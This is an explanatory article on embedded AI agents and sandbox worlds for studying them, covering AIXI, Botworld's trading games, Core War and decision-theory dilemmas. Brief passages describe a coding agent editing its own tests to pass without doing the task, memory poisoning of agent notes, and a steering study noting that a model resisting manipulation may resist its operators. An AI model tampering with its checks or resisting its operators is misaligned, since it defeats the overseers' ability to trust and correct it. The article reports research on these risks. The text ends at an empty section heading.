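# Sandbox Environments for Studying Embedded AI Agents

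## What is an embedded agent, and why study one in a sandbox?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. In artificial intelligence, an agent is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Textbook theory usually places the agent outside its environment, where events in the environment can't affect it. But real programs run on physical computers and keep their memories in files, so an agent with enough access can read, change or delete its own workings, on purpose or by accident. Some AI safety researchers have proposed studying such agents in sandboxes, which are isolated artificial worlds where a researcher can watch an agent act and then reset everything, without effects outside. Only a handful of these worlds exist. Most of the literature consists of proposals, and the experiments are small.

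### Alexei and Emmy

The usual explanation of the difference comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. The survey opens with two cartoon characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can reach it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and her head is too small to hold an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve herself and other things can damage her.

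Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic (other authors say Cartesian). They sort the difficulties Emmy faces into four problems, which they warn are heavily entangled.

One problem in decision theory is how to define the best action for an agent that is itself part of what it reasons about. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and it takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches long enough, it will prove that taking the ten yields nothing, and so it will take the five. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent does not take the ten. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

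The problem of embedded world models is how to reason about a world that does not fit inside the reasoner. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out those the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one. If a robot stored a perfect map of its building, the map would have to include the robot's own memory, which contains the map.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or becomes a more capable successor. A program that rewrites itself to become smarter has to judge whether the smarter version will still pursue the same goals, using only the abilities it has before the rewrite.

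Subsystem alignment is the same problem within a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may need money and set up a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent can then suggest plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent can create such a sub-agent unintentionally whenever it searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain agents.

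### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so defecting is the rational choice in classical game theory. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

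If the two players are identical copies of one program and receive identical inputs, they will choose alike, so either both get 3 points or both get 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. An agent that regards its policy as separate from the world doesn't connect the two choices, and it defects.

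The copies don't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, the expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q for defecting, so cooperating scores higher on average when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should reason this way. Causal decision theorists object that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, so they would defect at any value of q. The situation is not unusual for software, since one company may run thousands of agents on the same model.

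### Where a simulator separates agent from world

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, normally assumes the agent is in Alexei's position. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions given the history so far. The environment then returns the next observation and reward. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

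A simulator implements this loop in code. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environment by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what the agent did in a given state. This definition does not include the agent's policy. In a chess simulator, for example, the state records the positions of the pieces but not the neural network that picks the moves, so no move can alter the network. Nor can a move alter the rule that awards a point for checkmate. The program that trains the network is separate from the simulator and calls it through a function that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward.

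To embed the agent, a designer has to move that boundary. One way is to store the agent's program or memory inside the state, where the transition function can change it. Another is to route the reward through an object in the world that the agent could interfere with. Either change is easy to code but removes an assumption that the usual guarantees about learning rely on.

The best-known statement of those guarantees is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs, assuming that it will also choose well later. No computer can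 run AIXI because the calculation never finishes, though Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable version that limits running time and program length. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and since it is not computable itself, none of those worlds contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

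The same paper tests the most obvious repair, which is to let the agent explain its own actions by the same kind of rules it uses to explain its observations. This can fail in a very simple world, where the reward at each step repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions the modified agent never properly learns this pattern. The result is limited because the proof needs an adversary to pick the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence by itself. A technical adjustment to the agent's probabilities also lets it learn any deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a variant called reflective AIXI, which can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they regard its treatment of self-improvement as an open question. Theory so far offers little about an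 agent with a small memory and a file it could delete by mistake, which is a large part of the reason for building small worlds and observing how agents behave in them.

### Language-model agents are partly embedded

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, files and memory, so it can act over many steps. The program around the model is called its scaffold, or harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory and the logic that controls the loop as the parts of a scaffold.

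Such an agent shares some features with Alexei and more with Emmy. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes this mixture formally. The model's parameters stay fixed. At each step, the scaffold assembles a text from the task, the history so far, and a store of lasting memory and installed skills. The model reads that text and writes an output, which the scaffold turns into an operation. The operation may act on the outside world, or it may read or modify the memory and skills. If it modifies them, the scaffold builds the next text from the altered store. Unlike a move in chess, an action can therefore change the memory and skills the agent thinks with at the next step.

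How embedded an agent is depends on its permissions. An agent that writes software typically works in a folder of files, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists editing a code repository or a memory shared by several agents as ordinary agent actions. The folder may hold the agent's instructions and its notes on earlier work. It often also holds the tests that decide whether the work succeeded, and an agent that can edit those tests can pass them without doing the task. Changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task is called tampering. If the scaffold's source code is on the same disk and the agent has permission to write there, it can change that code too. The model's parameters are usually on another server that the agent can't reach, so "partly embedded" seems the right description, though it can stop being accurate if the permissions change.

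### Pepper's case for a sandbox

Keenan Pepper, then a lead software engineer at Salesforce, spoke at the Foresight Institute's July 2023 workshop on cryptography, security and AI. The public record of the talk is a recording and a six-sentence summary, which appears in the workshop report by Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023), *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, and on the institute's page for the recording.

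Pepper argues that an embedded agent is open to manipulation because its environment can affect its cognition. Someone who wants to mislead Alexei can only show him false information on the screen, which he can still examine and doubt. Emmy's enemies can also interfere with the part of her that does the doubting. Similarly, a stranger could add a line to a language-model agent's notes, and the agent would later read it as its own conclusion. Pepper wanted researchers to study such cases in a safe sandbox before anyone embeds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) in the real world. In the talk, Pepper also suggested games in which agents succeed by revealing their internal states.

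The case for doing this early is fairly strong. A researcher can reset a sandbox after a failure, unlike the real world, and can run small agents many times with little compute. But the argument also depends on the premise that weak agents in a toy world fail in the same ways as strong agents outside it, and six sentences are too few to defend that. Someone who doubts the premise could accept everything Pepper says about manipulation and still expect little from the experiments.

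Pepper does not seem to have published a sandbox since. Two papers from 2026 list a Keenan Pepper, very probably the same person, among researchers at the company AE Studio, and both study parts of the idea without building a sandbox. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed a model's internal activity towards an irrelevant topic while it was answering a question. The largest model they tried, Llama-3.3-70B, broke off, started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases; the smaller models did so in under 1%. The researchers also point out that the model cannot tell an attack from a helpful correction, so a model that resists manipulation may resist its operators too. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small add-on that helps a model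 describe its own internal states in words. The correct topic was the top match 94% of the time with the add-on and about 1% of the time without it. In the steering experiments, the researchers altered the model's cognition themselves, and neither paper has an environment that could alter it or an agent with anything to gain from such a change.

The idea of testing agents in an artificial world predates the talk. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argued that people would probably never be able to prove that very capable systems will behave well, in part because real agents have limited resources and others can spy on them or attack their hardware. Hibbard suggested instead running a proposed agent inside a simulation of the real world, with goals that refer only to the simulation. People would look at the results only after the run had ended, so that the agent could not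 converse with them.

### Isolation and embeddedness

Hibbard's design also shows why the word "sandbox" needs care, since the simulation exists mainly to keep the agent's actions away from real people. The agent under test is still formally a function that receives a history and returns an action, like Alexei, although Hibbard allows that it might get the simulated world to do some of its computing.

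Security engineers commonly use "sandbox" to mean a sealed compartment on a computer, such as a virtual machine, where a suspicious program can run without harming anything else. This isolation doesn't determine whether the program can reach its own workings. For example, a chess-playing network is still entirely dualistic when it runs in a sealed virtual machine, and a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions is partly embedded even if it runs on somebody's laptop with no isolation.

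A sandbox for embedded agents has to provide both properties. A fairly simple check for the second is whether an event inside the world, such as an action by the agent or by another agent, can change the agent's program, its memory or the feedback it learns from, and whether that change then affects what the agent does next. The proposal *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* addresses this directly by calling for an automaton, a world that updates step by step under fixed rules, with agents that live inside it and face dilemmas. Botworld also passes the check, because its robots can read and rewrite one another's programs.

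## What did Botworld show about agents whose programs can be read and rewritten?

Botworld is a simulated grid world whose robots can read one another's programs and take one another apart. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in April 2014. MIRI announced it in *New Report* as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents.

Botworld's main result concerns AIXItl, the version of Hutter's ideal agent with limits on running time and program length. Soares designed a five-step trading game and argued that AIXItl could never win it, no matter how large its computer or how long its training, although a short handwritten program wins every time. The argument relies only on the game's rules. Nobody could test it by running AIXItl, because even this limited version needs far more computing power than exists.

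### How the world works

A Botworld grid consists of squares and impassable walls, and a square can hold any number of robots and items. Each robot has an inventory, a memory divided into registers, a frame that sets how much it can carry, and a processor that sets how many instructions it can run per step. The items include cargo, shields and spare robot parts. Each player has a home square and scores the total value of what the robots on it are carrying when the game ends. Any robot on the square counts, so a player can start with one robot and finish with many.

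Soares (2014) posted the rules of Botworld as several hundred lines of code in *Illiterate Botworld*. A robot has seven commands: move, lift, drop, inspect, destroy, build and pass. Normally a robot sees only the frames and inventories of the robots around it, plus what they just did. Inspecting one of them returns its processor speed and the full contents of its memory. Destroying a robot breaks it into parts with empty registers. Building turns a frame, a processor and any number of registers into a new robot, which starts with whatever program the builder supplies. So one robot can rewrite another by destroying it and building a new one from its parts.

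A robot's shields protect it from being read or destroyed. Each inspection or attack uses up one shield, and if a robot faces more of these in one step than it has shields, they all succeed.

A robot's program is in register 0. Its latest input arrives in register 1, and it writes its next command to register 2. The machine has only four instructions, which empty a register, join two pieces of data, split one in two, or copy a register if another register is empty. A program can replace itself by copying data into register 0, and any program that runs for long has to do this, because the machine removes each instruction from register 0 when executing it. If the machine reaches an illegal instruction, such as one that refers to a register that doesn't exist, it empties all the robot's registers, and the robot does nothing useful again unless another robot rebuilds it.

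*Exploring Botworld*, a follow-up post released with version 1.1, describes each step as two phases. In the environment phase, the simulator takes the command from each robot's register 2 and works out the results. If two robots try to lift the same item, for example, neither gets it. In the computation phase, each robot's program runs for as many instructions as its processor allows and leaves a command in register 2. A command therefore takes effect one step after the program chooses it, and this delay matters in the trading game.

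Some of the dualistic boundary remains, because robot parts are indivisible and no robot can edit a single register inside another. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this and said that what mattered was that the boundary could be broken. They also tried to keep the rules simple enough that somebody could, in principle, build Botworld inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid world where each cell is either on or off.

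### Two familiar games

Version 1.1 of Botworld includes a prisoner's dilemma. Two robots start in their own players' home squares, each holding an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. Each robot either stays or moves into the opponent's square. If both move, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one moves, its player gets nothing and the other player gets $3, so staying corresponds to defecting. The game lasts only one step, which leaves neither robot time to inspect the other first, so it makes no use of the robots' readable programs.

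The stag hunt tests coordination. Each of the two player robots has time to attack one target, take an item and get home. Two "hare" robots have no shields and carry something of low value. The "stag" carries two valuable items and one shield, so the players can take the items only if both attack it in the same step. A player that attacks the stag alone gets nothing.

The original report gives a simpler example of how readable programs make a difference. In a dualistic world, an agent that can work out what the best program would do can do the same thing and earn the same reward. This fails if a robot reads the agent's program and rewards the agent only if that program is "do nothing ever". The agent can work out that doing nothing is best, and then do nothing, but it still gets no reward because its program is one that worked out the answer, not "do nothing ever".

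### The Precommitment game

The trading game builds on this example. It has two cells and two robots and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell, which is home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and enough shields that Rob cannot destroy Omega in time. Omega runs a simple four-state program. It drops its cargo in step 3, but only if it has first verified that Rob will drop the $1 cargo in the same step.

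Predicting Rob by simulation would be too expensive, since Rob's program may be enormous. Omega instead inspects Rob and compares the first eight registers with a template. Besides the program, input and output registers, the template covers these five:

- Register 3 is empty.
- Register 4 holds the command to drop the first item.
- Register 5 holds a wait loop, which runs until the simulator empties the output register at the next step, and then starts register 6.
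- Register 6 copies the drop command into the output register and then starts register 7.
- Register 7 holds another wait loop, which can lead to any code at all when it ends.

Once Rob's machine is in the first wait loop, it can't run any other code before it sends the drop command. Omega can verify this without understanding the rest of Rob's memory. The check rejects some robots that would have made the trade, but it should never accept one that wouldn't.

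The winning sequence uses all five steps:

1. Rob moves right, into Omega's cell.
2. Rob waits with its registers in the required form while Omega inspects them.
3. Rob drops the $1 cargo and Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Rob lifts the $100 cargo.
5. Rob moves left and is home when the game ends.

Soares included a small program that plays this way. He noted that it's hardly a rational agent, since it follows a fixed script and learns nothing. The interesting question was whether a general learning agent could find the same solution.

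### Why AIXItl loses

To test AIXItl, Soares imagined giving Rob a register machine large enough to hold it. Register 1 is AIXItl's input channel and register 2 is its output channel. The reward is the value of the cargo in the home square if Rob is home at the end, and zero otherwise. The game repeats indefinitely, and Rob's memory carries over between rounds, because any learning agent needs experience.

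AIXItl's decisions determine only what goes into register 2. The rest of the memory holds its program and working data, and the program runs the same kind of search whatever AIXItl decides. Omega's check also depends on registers 3 to 7, so nothing AIXItl can choose will pass it. The best AIXItl can do is stay home with its $1. A larger machine wouldn't help, and neither would the full, uncomputable AIXI.

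More training doesn't help either. AIXItl could learn, correctly, that none of its commands ever gets Omega to drop the cargo, and its choice of commands would still be as good as possible. AIXItl is supposed to do at least as well as any other program with the same limits on time and length. (Strictly, the claim covers only rival programs whose performance can be proved, as one reader noted.) That claim fails here because it assumes that a program affects the world only through its output. In Botworld, Omega can also look at the program itself, and a tiny script beats AIXItl because of what Omega finds in the registers.

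A long exchange followed about whether AIXI could at least learn that it has a body. One reader thought it could, because some of the worlds AIXI considers contain a robot that behaves almost exactly like AIXI, and AIXI should come to favor those worlds if they predict its experience well.

The problem arises because AIXI, when it plans, averages over what it might observe, weighting each observation by its probability, but assumes that each of its own later actions will be the best one available at the time. The formula does not represent a future in which damage or rewriting has changed how the agent chooses. Soares concluded that AIXI wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the memory its program runs in, because it assumes that it will go on acting like AIXI.

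There is a partial way around this, because AIXI's list of possible worlds includes some in which its output stops having any effect after a certain moment and a different program takes over the robot. An agent that believed in such a world could plan for its successor. But the successor would have to be computable, so it couldn't be AIXI itself, and AIXI gives such worlds little weight because they are complicated. One of them would also have to become AIXI's leading explanation before it had seen any modification. The reader who had started the exchange eventually agreed that there was a boundary, in that the simulated world determines what AIXI observes but not what AIXI then does.

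### The HeatingUp game

Real agents rarely meet a trading partner who checks eight registers against a template, so Soares added a second example in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1 whatever Rob does.

Rob can exploit only after a long calculation, and long calculations heat up a computer. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if it rises. A sensible agent that knows this should avoid heavy calculation, cooperate and collect 2. AIXItl searches through a vast number of programs before every action and cannot skip this search, so it heats up and gets 1.

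This game remained a thought experiment because Botworld has no heat. But it is the more realistic of the two, since a computer's power use, response time and temperature all leak information about what it is doing.

One reader suggested that Rob could run hot all the time and still cooperate on most rounds, so that Omega could learn nothing from the temperature. If Rob cooperates with probability p, Omega expects 2p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever p is above one half. Rob then averages 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, which is nearly 2.5 when p is just above one half, compared with 2 from honest cooperation. Soares replied that the trick would fail against his Omega, which follows its rule openly and without exception, but he accepted that other strategies might work against a more flexible opponent. HeatingUp therefore depends more on Omega's commitment than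 it first appears to.

### Objections to the argument

Several readers thought that Soares was attacking a claim nobody had made. The proof that AIXI is optimal applies only to ergodic worlds, roughly those where the agent can recover from any mistake. A world where a robot can wreck its own program isn't ergodic. No agent does well in every world where mistakes are permanent, since an action that ruins the agent forever in one world may be the only way to succeed in another.

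This is a fair reading of the theorem, but it doesn't explain why AIXItl loses the Precommitment game. AIXItl would lose even if every round began with an undamaged Rob, because Omega responds to the contents of registers that AIXItl's commands don't reach. Soares said he wasn't disputing the theorem. He claimed that AIXI leaves out something he wanted to study, and that building a safe general AI is a different problem from building better approximations of AIXI. He considered this claim fairly weak and obvious.

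Soares had also anticipated the objection that AIXItl could win from outside Botworld. If it were choosing which program to load into Rob, it could learn to choose the winning script. Soares agreed, but argued that any agent people build will be inside the world, so the version that fails is the relevant one.

A more damaging objection concerns how AIXItl is connected to the robot. Soares's setup translates AIXItl's output only into commands in register 2. One reader proposed instead that the robot run AIXItl on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. AIXItl would observe the contents of the robot's memory, and its action would be a complete new program for the robot. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program to the end, and then reload the backup. AIXItl would treat the rewriting as an ordinary action, so its dualistic assumptions would do much less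 harm.

This arrangement could probably pass Omega's check. Omega ignores everything after the eighth register, so the backup could go there, and Omega allows the last wait loop to lead to code that fetches the cargo and restores AIXItl. The reader's plan to guarantee that every new program stops by itself would need care, because Omega requires loops that wait for the outside world. The reader also admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega might object to the backup.

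Soares replied to a similar suggestion that an AIXItl whose output can change its own program is no longer AIXItl after the first step. The proofs about how it learns then stop applying, and the new program may not even have a model of the world. This argument holds for the most obvious way of putting AIXItl in a robot, which lets it overwrite itself directly. It has less force against the backup scheme, where the original program returns unchanged after each excursion, so it doesn't show that every way must fail. About a decade later, Wyeth looked into the question and could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, which led to the paper by Wyeth and Hutter.

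Another reader questioned the comparison with the winning script, arguing that the script's advantage came from its author knowing the rules and had little to do with being "embedded". A learning agent that could write to its own program would almost certainly destroy itself before it learned anything, unless self-modification were hard to do by accident. Botworld's code supports this worry, since one illegal instruction erases the robot's whole memory.

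Soares had no learning agent that could win. He thought it might be possible to train a variant of AIXItl that behaves normally most of the time and also learns to satisfy Omega, but he didn't know how, or whether it could be done. When a reader objected that people can't reprogram or cool their own brains at will either, he answered that human limits are no reason to stop caring about what an ideal agent should be able to do. That seems right as a goal. But without a learner that succeeds, we can't tell from the game how much of AIXItl's failure comes from its dualism and how much from the difficulty of learning safe self-modification at all.

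### What Botworld was for

The post *Exploring Botworld* presented Botworld as a tool for reasoning about formal models of AI, not as a place to train learning agents. The plan was to put complicated agents into simple games, find out where a model breaks down, and reduce the problem to a minimal example that others could look at. Readers were welcome to write amusing games, and one had suggested a programming competition with prizes, but the post ruled out any plan to make Botworld more than "an explanatory tool".

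Some readers doubted that Botworld could do more. The strategies that interested MIRI involve programs that analyze each other, prove things about each other and build successors. One reader asked whether Botworld would ever contain a nontrivial case where such strategies were useful, since automated proof and complex planning seemed to need far more computation than its robots had. Another compared it with Core War, an older game of battling programs, where studying an opponent is rarely worth the time. The designers had partly foreseen the problem. They wrote in their report that many robots would need to reason about the laws of Botworld, that writing those laws in the robots' four-instruction language is not trivial, and that an easier language might have to replace it.

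The Precommitment game avoids heavy computation by having Omega only compare eight registers with a template, but the doubters had a different kind of analysis in mind. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* later called Botworld useful but "pretty complex", which is fair because Botworld needs frames, processors, shields and cargo before two programs can interact.

Soares preferred to study self-modification with models designed for it, such as Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, in which the agent is part of the environment from the start. These models have their own difficulties. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world and reasons about them in formal logic. A naive design can put off an important task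 forever, because each version concludes that the next one will do it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues' self-predicting agents, which cooperate with their own copies in the prisoner's dilemma, are relevant to the part of the AIXI problem that concerns beliefs. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent, and predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about which universe it is in.

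In an invented example, an agent about to play the prisoner's dilemma considers two universes equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that chance is 0.18. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 on average, and defecting yields 5 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.72. An agent that learned nothing from its own choice would put the chance at 0.5 either way and defect.

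This example builds the similarity between the players into its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues show that it also follows from a preference for simple explanations. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse most of one program for the other. An agent that gives more weight to shorter descriptions will therefore expect some similarity from the outset. It doesn't need to read the other agent's code, as Omega does, or to know that the two are copies.

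These predictions become reliable only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI does not meet this condition whenever its world contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with reflective oracles, mathematical devices that give consistent answers about programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that agents that meet the condition end up close to an equilibrium in which each plays its best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

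This addresses AIXI's fixed assumption about its future fairly directly. An agent that predicts its own actions from evidence can, in principle, consider that it will act differently after something changes its program, which would give it a reason to protect its memory from the cosmic ray. The idealized version still needs unlimited computing power, so it would be no better than AIXItl at keeping cool in the HeatingUp game. In the Precommitment game, self-prediction would let Rob foresee that Omega will refuse the trade, but Rob would still need a command that writes to registers 3 to 7.

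## What happens when agents are programs in one shared memory?

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, every program can write to any part of the memory it runs in. A program in Rob's position could edit the registers that Omega checks, though Omega could edit them too. This makes Core War simpler than Botworld and in some ways more embedded. But quick attacks usually beat careful analysis, which makes it hard to study how agents reason about each other. A 2019 proposal would have changed the rules to make room for reasoning, but it seems nobody built it. A large 2026 experiment kept the old rules and used a language model to write programs that fight better.

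### How Core War works

Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a language whose instructions each do one small thing, such as copying a value. The simulator loads the warriors at random places in a ring of memory, typically 8,000 cells, so that counting 8,000 cells forward leads back to the start. Each cell holds one instruction, which refers to other cells by their distance from it.

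Each warrior begins with one process, which is a pointer to the cell it will execute next. The simulator executes one instruction for each warrior in turn. A process dies if it reaches an instruction it can't execute, usually DAT, which only holds data. The last warrior with a living process wins.

The memory doesn't distinguish code from data, so a warrior can copy a DAT into the path of an opponent's process and wait for the process to execute it. Warriors also commonly rewrite their own instructions as they run. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard strategies. Bombers scatter DATs through the memory, replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners look for an opponent before they attack. A warrior can also start extra processes. These share its turns, so each one runs more slowly, but an opponent has to stop them all.

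In *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, Miles (2021) called Core War a successful model of "nearly fully-embedded agents". The agents are not fully embedded because the simulator holds the process pointers, and no program can edit them. Miles also saw a serious limitation: Core War has only one goal, so agents have little to learn, and the game can't represent ordinary useful tasks.

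Researchers in artificial life have built similar worlds where programs evolve. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. Some evolved into parasites that reproduced by running their neighbors' copying code. Avida, a later system, placed programs on a two-dimensional grid and rewarded them for logic tasks, and some evolved to carry out complex ones. Each program in Avida had a private memory, so Tierra is closer to an embedded world. Evolution selected the programs in both worlds for copying themselves and, in Avida, for doing logic, so they provide little evidence about how an agent that plans would treat a neighbor whose program it could read.

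### Why it rarely pays to study an opponent

The reader who compared Botworld with Core War thought that single instructions in Core War were too powerful. A short loop can change much of the shared memory before an opponent has worked anything out.

Suppose, for example, that a bomber runs a loop of three instructions. The first adds 10 to a target distance, the second copies a DAT to the target, and the third jumps back to the first. The bomber drops one bomb every three steps, ten cells apart, so it needs 800 bombs and 2,400 steps to cover 8,000 cells. Any opponent at least ten cells long is hit, on average after about 1,200 steps. A process that is hit dies only if it executes the bomb.

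Suppose the opponent tries to analyze the bomber before acting. The bomber occupies only four cells (its loop and the DAT it copies), so the opponent must check every fourth cell to be sure of finding it. At three instructions per check, the search takes up to 6,000 steps, or 3,000 on average. By then the bomber has gone all the way around the memory, and the opponent hasn't begun its analysis. Scanners exist because a test as crude as "is anything at this address?" can still be worth making.

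The same reader suggested limiting how far a copy instruction can reach, or making long copies take more time. If the bomber could reach only 100 cells either way, it would threaten 200 cells at once, or 2.5% of the ring, but it could still cover the whole ring by moving. If it spent 30 steps dropping ten bombs over the next 100 cells and another 30 copying itself to the far end, eighty such moves would take it round the ring in 4,800 steps, only twice as long as before. A limit on reach probably has to be combined with another constraint, such as slow copying or scarce energy. Another reader thought that starting the programs very far apart would also give them time to study each other.

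### A proposal for dilemmas in memory

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* starts from Core War and tries to turn it into a test of reasoning. The author also considered Conway's Game of Life, which can in principle run any program, but thought it too verbose for anyone to write dilemmas in by hand. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists the post under the username lemonhope. It was one of many that participants in MIRI's summer fellows program wrote on August 22, 2019, a day set aside for writing up their ideas.

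The author wanted a world that could express the standard dilemmas of decision theory. These include the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to escape Death, who has predicted where he will go. The only dilemma the author considered essential was the choice between five and ten dollars.

An agent must also be able to discover which dilemma it is in. A program that passes one known test is trivial to write, so the same program must face many tests and learn its options and their payoffs by reading the memory. Core War has no input channel. A warrior uses information through conditional jumps, such as "if this value is less than that one, continue from another cell". The author suspected that every other way of using information might reduce to conditional jumps.

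The author proposed placing dollars around the simulated world and scoring agents by how much they collect. The simulator would take a file describing an environment and one or more files containing agents, then report each agent's total, so a designer could swap in a different agent and compare. The author hoped that agents would develop self-knowledge, model the world and build successors because these abilities help them earn money, without any physical law that favors them. The simulator should also run fast enough for a computer to search for good agents automatically. There could be a contest, with some environments kept private so that nobody could tailor an agent to them.

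The hardest requirement was Omega, a reliable predictor. Perfect simulation is impossible from inside the world, but fairly good prediction should be possible. Agents need to understand what Omega is doing without being able to sabotage it. The author suggested read-only zones, or giving Omega ten turns for each of the agent's, and considered moving Omega outside the world. All of these would make the dilemmas easier to build, but they would also restore some of the separation between agent and world that the project was meant to remove.

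Memory is a circular tape of slots. Each slot holds a value and two flags, one for whether it contains money and one for whether an agent's pointer is there. An instruction takes up three slots, which hold an operation followed by the relative positions of the two values it works on. For example, if the operation is ADD and the next two slots contain 5 and −2, the machine adds the value five slots ahead to the value two slots back and stores the sum in the latter slot. The pointer then moves forward three slots, unless the instruction was a jump. Invalid operations kill the agent, but DAT is harmless here and just stores data. Two instructions let an agent jump if a given slot contains money or another agent's pointer.

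This draft leaves large gaps. None of the listed instructions starts a second pointer, so an agent could write a successor into memory but could run it only by jumping into it. The dilemmas also rely on walls, which the rules never define. The author wondered whether limiting jumps to about 100 slots would let Omega surround itself with a wall that nothing could cross.

### Omega's problem

The prisoner's dilemma is the easiest case to set up. Two programs can read each other's code, and each moves left to defect or right to cooperate. Omega kills both if they haven't decided after 1,000 steps. In the identical-twin version, Omega copies one agent into two places.

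Transparent Newcomb is much harder. In the usual version, an agent sees two open boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would leave the first box, and is empty otherwise. An agent that sees both boxes full would get $1,000 more by taking both, but an agent inclined to do that will usually find the second box empty.

In the proposal, Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent:

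1. Omega searches the memory for the agent.
2. It makes a copy nearby and puts walls around it.
3. It adds code to the end of the copy that will hand the pointer back.
4. It runs the copy.
5. If the copy takes one box, Omega destroys the walls around the money.
6. Omega starts the real agent.

The author didn't know how to do the last step. The fourth step is also risky, because Omega appears to run the copy with its own pointer. If the copy loops forever or jumps somewhere else, Omega never runs again. The author knew that a predictor had to avoid both problems but had no solution.

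The copy can also read the memory around it. It could notice the walls and the extra code, take one box for that reason, and leave the real agent free to take both. And as sketched, the other box contains $0, so the agent gains nothing by taking both. A working version would need a second prize. Botworld's Omega avoided most of these problems because it only read Rob's program and never ran it.

The agent's side is even vaguer. The agent has to find Omega's program, recognize that it copies and runs agents, infer that it controls the walls around the money, and conclude that taking one box pays better. Then the agent writes a 1 in an agreed place, perhaps marked with a sequence such as 1-2-3-3-2-1. The author wrote "somehow" in most of these steps and called the sketch "probably very flawed".

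### How the author expected it to fail

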